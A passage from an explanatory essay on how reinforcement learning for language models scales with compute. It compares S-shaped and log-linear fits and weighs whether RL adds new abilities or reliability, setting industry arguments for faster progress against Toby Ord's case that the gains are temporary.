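| How the algorithm scales advantages and averages over tokens | Mostly efficiency |

Precision matters because one program generates the attempts and another trains the model, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Model size had an especially large effect. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, surpassed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used.

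The division between ceiling and efficiency is less clear than it appears in the table. When the researchers removed one choice at a time from the finished recipe, most versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A choice may therefore raise the ceiling of a poor recipe but do little for a good one.

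A ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of training problems. A developer who only adds compute will eventually gain very little, but training a larger model or collecting harder problems might still improve results, so the curve can't show that RL as a whole is near its limit.

### How far the curve can predict

Khatri and colleagues tested their largest run at only twice the compute used for the fit, while pretraining trends have held over a far wider range.

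Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear law, under which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log10(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen reference compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. This law has no upper limit, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

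The two laws can be almost impossible to tell apart over a short range. In the invented run above, the pass rate goes from 0.333 to 0.400 to 0.467 as compute doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours. A straight line on a logarithmic axis fits these three points perfectly. Extending it gives:

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (end of the fit) | 0.467 | 0.467 |
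| 40,000 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| 160,000 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.843 |

At twice the fitted compute, the two laws' predictions differ by 0.013. This is hard to detect because Khatri and colleagues put the error on their estimated ceilings at 0.02, based on three runs of the same recipe. At fifty times the fitted compute, one law predicts almost no further gain from more RL, while the other predicts large gains.

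Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, for 200 steps and fitted both the log-linear law and the S-shaped curve to the results. Both fitted about equally well. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone followed the log-linear law more closely, while one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. The predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

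They also derived both laws from a simplified account of RL in which the model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training gradually shifts probability towards strategies that succeed. Either formula approximates the resulting curve over a limited range, so a good fit early in training is weak evidence for what will happen much later.

Longer extrapolations have worked in games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents at Google DeepMind on two video games and predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. The agents' average game score was too irregular to extrapolate, so the team used an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often one outscores another on the same game levels. In one game, the best model size did not always grow with compute, which the team took as a reason to doubt that scaling laws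 exist for every RL environment.

### Where to spend the compute

Within an RL run, the developer has to divide the compute between problems, attempts and training steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured compute by the total number of attempts:

total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

With 32 problems per step, a budget of about a million attempts allows 4,096 steps with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 steps with 512. More steps update the model more often, while more attempts per problem base each update on more evidence and are more likely to find a rare correct solution.

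In experiments on three models, which took about 120,000 GPU-hours in total, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. For one model, it levelled off at around 512 on easier problems, which the model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time. It levelled off at a lower number on hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that still produced no successes. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total number of attempts per step fixed.

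On easy problems, the extra attempts mainly made the model more consistent, so it more often got all four attempts right. On hard problems, they mainly increased the number of problems it solved at least once in four attempts. The extra attempts also reduced interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another.

The number of training problems limited how much compute could improve performance. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500 problems, it peaked at 256 attempts, and increasing to 512 worsened results on new problems because the model overfitted, meaning it adapted too closely to its training set.

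*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes scoring in the compute budget. Checking a numerical answer with a program takes very little compute, but using a model to judge each attempt takes more.

How much to spend on pretraining before RL begins is a larger question. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied it with chess, where models are cheap to train and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they obtained this law:

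R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt. L is the loss after pretraining, and f(L) is the R that a model with that loss reaches at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. C_RL is the RL compute used. The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and even more on the number of pretraining tokens, D.

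Better pretraining therefore raises both a model's score at a given amount of RL compute and its gain from adding more. Suppose a weaker model scores 0.40 at the reference compute and gains 0.05 from each tenfold increase, while a stronger one scores 0.50 and gains 0.07. With ten times the reference compute, they score 0.45 and 0.57, and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.12. If the same holds for commercial models, neglecting pretraining would eventually make RL less productive, so developers could not simply switch from one to the other when the first stops yielding worthwhile gains.

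The best share of total compute for RL grew with the budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted law gives about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. Both are far above R1-Zero's 3.75%, but a developer can't use the chess results to choose the share for a language model. The chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and the largest RL runs behind the law used about 10^20 FLOP, thousands of times less than Chinchilla's pretraining. The law is also log-linear in RL compute, so it fails once scores level off.

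Shen and colleagues also ran a small test outside chess. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and started RL from 14 checkpoints. Lower pretraining loss again predicted better results after RL, and checkpoints trained on more tokens improved faster. This supports the general relationship, but not any particular division of compute between pretraining and RL.

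### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL mostly improves reliability, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve, and developers have to keep improving pretraining. Scaling RL could carry progress further if RL creates new abilities.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for the first view. It compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the RL models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of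 the problems before RL than after it, with 128 attempts each.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, the model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model solves only the first.

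A model given many attempts might solve some problems by lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one benchmark, the original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. The pattern also appeared in coding, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. They also found that the original models could already produce the kinds of solutions that the RL models wrote. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did add new ways of reasoning.

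RL can lose rare solutions in at least two ways. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a simplified model in which training settles on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one appears in the samples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues argue that training on some problems makes the strategies it reinforces more likely on other problems too, where they may displace the one that would have worked.

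A month after Yue and colleagues published, Liu and colleagues reported in their ProRL paper that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies that the original model lacked. Training for that long needs special measures. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, reports that simply continuing one run made its coding scores drop sharply. The researchers had to reset parts of the training process before the model could improve further.

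Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, has since examined 20 published RL models, including ProRL's second version, and divided each gain into three parts. Finishing means answering before the token limit, and reliability means finished answers being correct more often. Reach means solving problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases.

When the token limit was tight, RL improved scores mostly because the models finished more of their answers within it. On one set of problems, the original models scored 0.44 with 4,000 tokens, and the RL models scored 0.68. With 64,000 tokens, the original models reached 0.80. ProRL's second version was trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and its whole gain on physics problems at that limit came from finishing more answers. Where the original model already had enough tokens, most of the gain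 came from greater reliability.

Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Testing with eight attempts can overstate new abilities, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. When Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, just 3.5% of the cases held up as evidence of new abilities. But this is a preprint by a single author, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and all of them started from models that could already reason at length. Physics also made up very little of most models' RL training, so the physics results partly measure how well mathematics training carries over to physics.

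Other results from 2026 show that RL can increase coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested the effect of RL on mathematics on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved. The success rate with one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and coverage rose from 34% to 51%. The same training reduced coverage on the 2024 AIME exam. On a set of programming contests, adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in coverage.

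The researchers also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Such a strategy may still not be new, because one that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

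The chess experiments are useful because Shen and colleagues could estimate how likely the model was to choose each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. This fits both sides' evidence, because RL narrows the model's choices on some problems and makes options it rarely used more likely on others.

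So far, the published evidence favours the view that RL mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do. The effect can still be large, especially on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 37% of the time. If RL produced this improvement, most users would see a new ability, even though the model had learned no new kind of step. The studies that compare models before and after RL mostly use problems that the model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that more RL and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities, and leading companies now train their agents on such tasks.

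## The case that more ways to scale mean faster progress

The most prominent advocates of this case run AI laboratories or sell them chips. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AI has four scaling laws, for pretraining, post-training, test-time compute and agents. According to the interview summary *#494* (2026), he sees compute as the ultimate limit on progress. OpenAI had said at the launch of o1 that scaling RL and inference compute faces different constraints from scaling pretraining, which implies that a developer who gets stuck on one way of scaling can still advance with another.

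Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives the fullest account in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He says that developers spend more on training, find ways to get the same result for less money, and occasionally find something new to scale. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. He guesses that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and says developers put the savings into better models instead of spending less, because more intelligent models are so valuable.

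Huang and Amodei both had reasons to stress compute. Huang sells it, and Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But researchers outside the industry took a similar view of RL. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes RL as early in its scaling curve and says it might keep advancing alongside pretraining.

### What an extra option guarantees

A developer who gains a new way to scale can always ignore it. The best result for a given budget therefore can't get worse, and it gets better if spending some of the budget on the new method works better than spending it all on the old ones. This is certain, but it guarantees at most a one-off jump.

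In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points to the score. If a developer's budget quadruples every year, its score rises by 12 points a year. A new method that raises the score as much as a tenfold budget increase would add 20 points once, when the developer adopts it, but the score would then keep rising by 12 points a year.

Epoch AI estimates that newer post-training cut the necessary pretraining compute roughly tenfold. If efficiency normally improves fourfold a year, this one-time gain is worth about 20 months of normal improvement. For progress to stay faster, the gains from the new axis would have to keep growing every year. Supporters give five reasons why they might.

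### A new axis starts from a low base

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Companies were rushing to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. The table shows what each tenfold increase would cost a developer that also spends $100 million (an invented figure) on pretraining.

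| Increase in RL spending | Extra cost | Rise in total training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million to $1 million | $0.9 million | 1% |
| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | 9% |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 82% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 450% |

A tenfold increase in pretraining would cost $900 million. The first two tenfold increases in RL together cost about a hundredth of that, so a developer can make both within months. Low costs also let more companies compete. Amodei thought DeepSeek had probably produced R1 very cheaply once it had V3, its pretrained base model. He called this period a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly as everyone scaled up RL.

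Developers could scale up RL with little added compute only for a short time. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Grok 4, which xAI released six months after R1, used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to *AI Scaling Laws*, a set of notes on interviews with Huang and others. Once RL takes half of a developer's training compute, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. RL's low starting point therefore explains a temporary speedup, which ends when RL compute catches up with pretraining compute.

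New ways to scale could explain a lasting speedup only if they kept arriving. If each one sped up progress for two years and a new one appeared every two years, progress would stay faster. The next could be scaling agents, the subject of Huang's fourth law. But there have been too few new ways to scale to estimate how often they arrive. The old trend may also already include the gains from earlier discoveries of this kind, in which case developers need new ones just to keep up the usual pace.

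### RL makes its own training data

Pretraining depends on human-written text, and the supply of good text is limited. RL needs only a task and a way to score attempts, because the model generates the attempts itself. According to the same notes, Huang has argued that compute rather than human output will limit the supply of data.

The think tank CFG made an early version of this argument in response to the 2024 reports of a plateau. A model that thinks for longer gets more answers right, which gives RL more successes to reinforce and helps check other AI-generated answers. Automatic checking might then allow a more general form of self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. In self-play, a program plays against itself and the rules determine who won. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games stay difficult, and the program needs no more human games to learn from.

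A language model can make unlimited attempts at a problem, but the supply of problems is limited. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems with attempts of up to 14,336 tokens. To produce 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of text used to pretrain leading models, a model would have to make about 20,000 full-length attempts at each problem. Long before that, it would solve many of the problems every time and learn nothing more from them. It might also overfit, as Cheng, Xie and colleagues found with a small set of problems.

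In Go, every game is a new problem of suitable difficulty with a reliable score. Mathematics and programming come fairly close, since a model can invent new problems and a program can check proofs or run tests. But someone still has to make sure the problems are worth learning from and the tests accept only correct solutions. No program can reliably score attempts at giving legal advice or running a business, and real results may take months. RL therefore eases the data limit most in fields with automatic checks, and any resulting speedup should be greatest there.

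### Gains on different axes may multiply

Suppose better pretraining triples what a developer gets from each unit of compute and better RL doubles it. Together they have the same effect as six times the compute. Scores typically rise with the logarithm of compute, so the two improvements' effects on the score add. If scores rise 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the threefold gain adds about 10 points, the twofold gain about 6, and the combined sixfold gain about 16.

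Gains that add together can still make progress faster over the long term. Suppose a score rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute and by another 8 with each tenfold increase in RL compute. If both kinds of compute quadruple every year, the score rises by about 17 points a year, compared with 12 from pretraining alone. RL's share of the budget doesn't need to grow for this to continue. But RL has to keep adding gains that more pretraining would not, without reaching a ceiling.

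The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better pretraining increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports a similar relationship between training and inference in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the best results required large amounts of both training and inference compute. Larger models also gained more from each token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy ones.

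Training and inference compute can also partly replace each other. By MIRI's figures, each tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute per use to get the same performance. To the extent that inference only replaces training, it does not make the trend steeper.

The second condition is more doubtful. MIRI found that performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined, and Khatri and colleagues found ceilings in RL. These ceilings can rise as models improve. According to The Decoder's report on the AISI study, newer models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets and can solve harder tasks with them. That fits the multiplication argument, but newer models differ from older ones in pretraining, RL and software, so the comparison can't show how much each axis contributes to the others.

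### Expensive answers can train cheaper models

Inference compute normally improves only the answer it is used for, but a developer can also use it to make training data. The developer lets a model use a lot of compute on many problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains a new model on them. The new model reaches similar answers with much less computation. If it is also given a lot of compute, it may solve problems that the first model couldn't, and the developer can train a third model on those solutions.

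AlphaZero improved in this way. Its search found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, and training made the network favour those moves, so the next search started from a stronger network. MIRI describes the equivalent loop for language models as a form of recursive self-improvement.

The loop could remove an important limit on inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that developers can increase inference compute only so far before AI costs too much to be useful, whereas they can spread training costs over all later use. Suppose an answer costs $10 with a large inference budget, and a model trained on a million such answers can produce one for $0.10. The training answers cost $10 million and each later answer saves $9.90, so they pay for themselves after about a million uses, excluding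 the cost of the training itself.

The first round of this process works. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exam, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale RL. Yue and colleagues also found that this kind of distillation can give a model ways of reasoning it lacked.

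Many people doubted at the time whether the method would work at anything like the scale of pretraining. Even at 10,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples make only 8 billion tokens, about a two-thousandth of the amount used to pretrain leading models. Relatively small sets of problems had produced good reasoning models, which suggested that the gains might come quickly and then stop. Problems with checkable answers were also scarce, and the training methods might fail in much longer runs.

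Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, provided some evidence at larger scale later that year. It used a language model to reword some of the factual and mathematical text in the 15.5 trillion tokens on which it pretrained its model Kimi K2. In a test, an early version trained once on each of ten rewordings answered about 29% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with about 24% when trained ten times on the original text. This shows that model-written text can be useful in pretraining, but not that a model's own reasoning can replace human text, because rewording mostly gets more out of what people have already written.

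Evidence from 2026 is suggestive at best. Better model-written data could explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster that year, but so could larger training runs. Falling prices aren't conclusive either, because models can get cheaper without learning from more expensive ones. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, and that training Sonnet involved no larger or more expensive model.

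Whether the loop could speed up progress for long depends on how much each round helps with the next. With 1,000 attempts per problem, a model can often find solutions to problems it solves 0.1% of the time. Suppose training on those solutions makes the model reliable on these problems and raises its success rate on harder ones from 0.001% to 0.1%. The next round then needs the same number of attempts per problem. If the rate on the harder problems stays at 0.001%, the next round needs 100 times as many, and the loop soon requires too much compute to continue. None of the results above shows which case is more typical of language models over many rounds.

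### Seeing capabilities early at a high price

More inference compute can reveal a capability before it is cheap enough for ordinary use. The size of this lead follows from simple arithmetic. If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of F each year, someone who spends M times the usual amount per task sees it this many years early:

lead = log M / log F

Suppose people usually pay $10 for a task, and a model can do a harder version today for $1,000. The harder version will cost $10 in two years if prices fall tenfold a year, or in almost three if they fall fivefold a year. By spending 100 times more now, people can therefore see the capability two to three years before it costs $10.

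| Spending per task (arithmetic, usual price $10) | Lead if prices fall 10× a year | Lead if prices fall 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| $1,000 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| $10,000 | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
| $100,000 | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |

Someone who keeps spending $1,000 per task gets a one-off jump of two to three years, then sees new capabilities arrive at the same rate as everyone else. To see progress at twice the normal rate, they would have to extend their lead by a year every year, which would mean increasing their spending per task five- to tenfold annually. Starting from $10, it would reach between about $160,000 and $10 million after six years. A company might pay that for a scientific discovery, but not for work that a person would do for $1,000.

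The arithmetic also holds only if extra compute can produce the capability at all. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, whereas more tokens hardly helped on the medical benchmark.

Tillman argues that compute extrapolation, the ability to benefit from more compute per task than a model used in training, probably speeds up the most impressive capabilities in particular. Suppose a training run consists of a million attempts that each use the same amount of compute. Making every attempt 100 times longer would take 100 times as much compute. But if the model can extrapolate, the developer can keep the original run and use 100 times the usual amount on one important problem, which adds only 0.01% to the compute used in training. Solving that one problem can be enough to show that the capability exists.

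Tillman applies the idea to more than longer chains of thought. A model might also use more agents than it did in training, or more loops if it is a looped transformer (a network that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly). He thinks performance could in many cases keep rising as compute per task grows to 1,000 or even a million times the amount used in training, or without limit. He expects extrapolation to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and coordinating agents, and says it could have a larger impact than ordinary test-time scaling.

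If there were a fixed limit on how far inference compute could usefully be scaled up, each new model would still get only the same head start over ordinary use. The most impressive capabilities would arrive faster year after year only if that limit kept rising and someone kept paying to reach it. If prices fall tenfold a year, using a million times the usual compute would give a six-year lead, but at a million times the usual cost.

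Most evaluations limit the compute an agent may use, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a low limit can hide part of their advantage over older ones. Raising the limit can make the measured trend steeper even if the models are the same.

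## The case that the boost is temporary

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks RL has given AI progress a large boost that is close to running out. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he argues that models improve slowly as developers add RL compute, and that developers could afford the large gains since 2024 only because they had started with so little of it. Once RL makes up much of the cost of training, most further gains from compute will have to come from longer chains of thought, which cost money every time the model is used.

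### The slopes of the o1 charts

Ord's main evidence comes from comparing the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, with one attempt per problem, against compute on a logarithmic axis. One chart shows compute used for RL, and the other shows compute used for answering. Ord had already complained in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that much of the excitement about such results came from misreading them.

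Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain:

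RL factor = (inference factor)²

Tripling inference compute is then worth about as much as ten times more RL, and 100 times more inference compute is worth 10,000 times more RL.

The 10,000 is rounded. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take 10^(60/16.5), or about 4,300, times as much RL. That difference is well within the error of reading numbers off a chart, but it shows how strongly these multiples depend on the slope.

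The inference slope has fairly broad support. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the AIME exam, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He acknowledges that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

The best additional evidence for the RL slope is a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, the successor to o1. The chart covers four orders of magnitude, three from o1's training and one from o3's, and accuracy on AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the earlier figure. OpenAI's presenters did not say what the horizontal axis measured, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely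 if the axis included pretraining.

Ord also compares how many tokens successive models need to reach the same scores. If o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, his rule predicts that it would need about a third as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts show roughly this. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software benchmark and a science benchmark. Ord infers that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not published how much RL GPT-5 received, so this comparison is weak support. The newer models may also have improved for reasons unrelated to RL, in which case RL contributed even less than these comparisons suggest.

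All of this evidence comes from one company, OpenAI. Ord argues that other developers' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much better returns from RL. But a company could match OpenAI's results with less RL compute or a better pretrained model, so similar quality is weak evidence of how steeply performance rises with RL compute.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the observation was interesting but the data were too limited for strong conclusions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, each slope rested on few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The last two objections still hold, but the missing numbers matter little because OpenAI later published a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range.

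Epoch AI's more important objection is that better training methods can make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small share of training costs. Developers have probably made it more efficient since, largely through better and more varied RL tasks.

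Ord's claim is narrower than this objection suggests. He told readers of his essays that by scaling he means only adding more processors, and he regards efficiency gains found by researchers as a different kind of progress. But a steeper slope would make RL more useful even if it came from those efficiency gains. It would also make his forecast too pessimistic, because he estimates the cost of much later training from the slope in 2024 and early 2025.

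### How much came from writing more

A model trained with RL is better at reasoning and also writes much more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor, informally known as Sonnet 3.6, and assumed that Anthropic had made 3.7 by adding RL to 3.6.

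He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at several answer lengths and drew a trend line through them. He then used the line to estimate the score 3.7 would get if it wrote only as many tokens as 3.6. The difference between that score and 3.6's actual score is the gain from RL at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from writing more (points) | Share from writing more |
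|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice version of the exam) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, Claude 3.7's longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.6's answers. If Anthropic also improved the pretrained model before making 3.7, that improvement produced part of the gain at the same answer length, and RL directly contributed even less.

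Ord took his data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which had found a roughly even split between training and longer reasoning. Epoch AI attributed all of Sonnet 3.7's gains over its predecessor with extended thinking switched off to training. But even in that mode, 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so Epoch AI's training share includes some of the benefit of writing more. Epoch AI also expressed the gains as equivalent increases in pretraining compute, whereas Ord split the benchmark points. His method measures more directly how much of the gain came from longer reasoning, although the shares would change with a different token limit.

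The split can't show what would have happened without RL, because Sonnet 3.6 could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. One reader raised this objection about xAI's Grok 4, which was trained with a large amount of RL. By Ord's rule, Grok 4 before RL should match the finished model if given 100 times more inference compute, which the reader found implausible. Ord agreed that RL makes longer chains of thought useful, but said his point was that a developer who pays for RL must also pay for the longer answers to get most of the benefit.

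Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding RL on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute. But it points out that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate therefore applies only where both methods work.

The Sonnet figures also cover only the step from a model with little RL to one with some. Ord says that measuring the effect of each further tenfold increase would be more important, but that outsiders lack the data to do it. His critic expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last one, mostly by letting models work productively for longer. Ord saw no real conflict with his view, since those longer tasks would also need more inference compute.

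### One bit per attempt

Ord's theoretical reason to expect low returns is that RL provides very little information per token. He measures this in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, and accounting for their frequencies reduces this to about 11 bits. A well-trained model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token fairly well, so the actual token adds only about 3 bits of information. The loss measures the same quantity in different units, and dividing Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to 2.8 bits per token.

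In RL with a right-or-wrong score, the model receives at most one bit for a whole attempt. It gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time, because a result that is easy to predict contains less information. For a success rate p, the average information is

−p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01.

Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by the early reasoning models. One bit per attempt is then 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token in pretraining. For an agent on a task that takes a person more than an hour, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which widens the gap to a factor of three million.

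These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A developer can give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt, though perhaps only a few more useful bits. The bits also differ in value. Much of the information in pretraining text is trivia, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

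Another reader found a gap between this theory and the o1 charts. If RL always provided 10,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining, a model would need 10,000 times more compute to reach a given level, but each further tenfold increase would still improve performance by just as much. The curve would shift to the right without becoming flatter, and Ord's case depends on it being flatter.

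Ord agreed that the theory did not have quite the right shape, and suggested correcting it to account for attempts getting longer during training. In DeepSeek's R1 work, their average length grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If the compute needed for a step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, the total compute for n steps grows with n². A developer who uses 100 times as much compute therefore gets only ten times as many steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by half that amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

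This would explain why RL has half the slope, but Ord noted that it rests on some large assumptions. If so, developers could avoid this reduction in slope by keeping attempts at a fixed length, though that is less attractive for training agents, whose most valuable tasks take many tokens.

Ord also suspects that RL produces narrower improvements than pretraining did. GPT-3 and GPT-4 picked up abilities that nobody had planned, because their training text covered almost every subject people write about. RL mostly improves the skills developers choose to train. DeepMind's earlier game-playing agents became superhuman at one game, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If Ord is right, a higher score in mathematics is now weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it used to be.

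The evidence is mixed. When Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, most benchmarks showed gains of more than five points from reasoning, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. But benchmarks tend to use questions with clear answers, where RL works best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which fits Ord's hypothesis better.

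### The end of cheap increases

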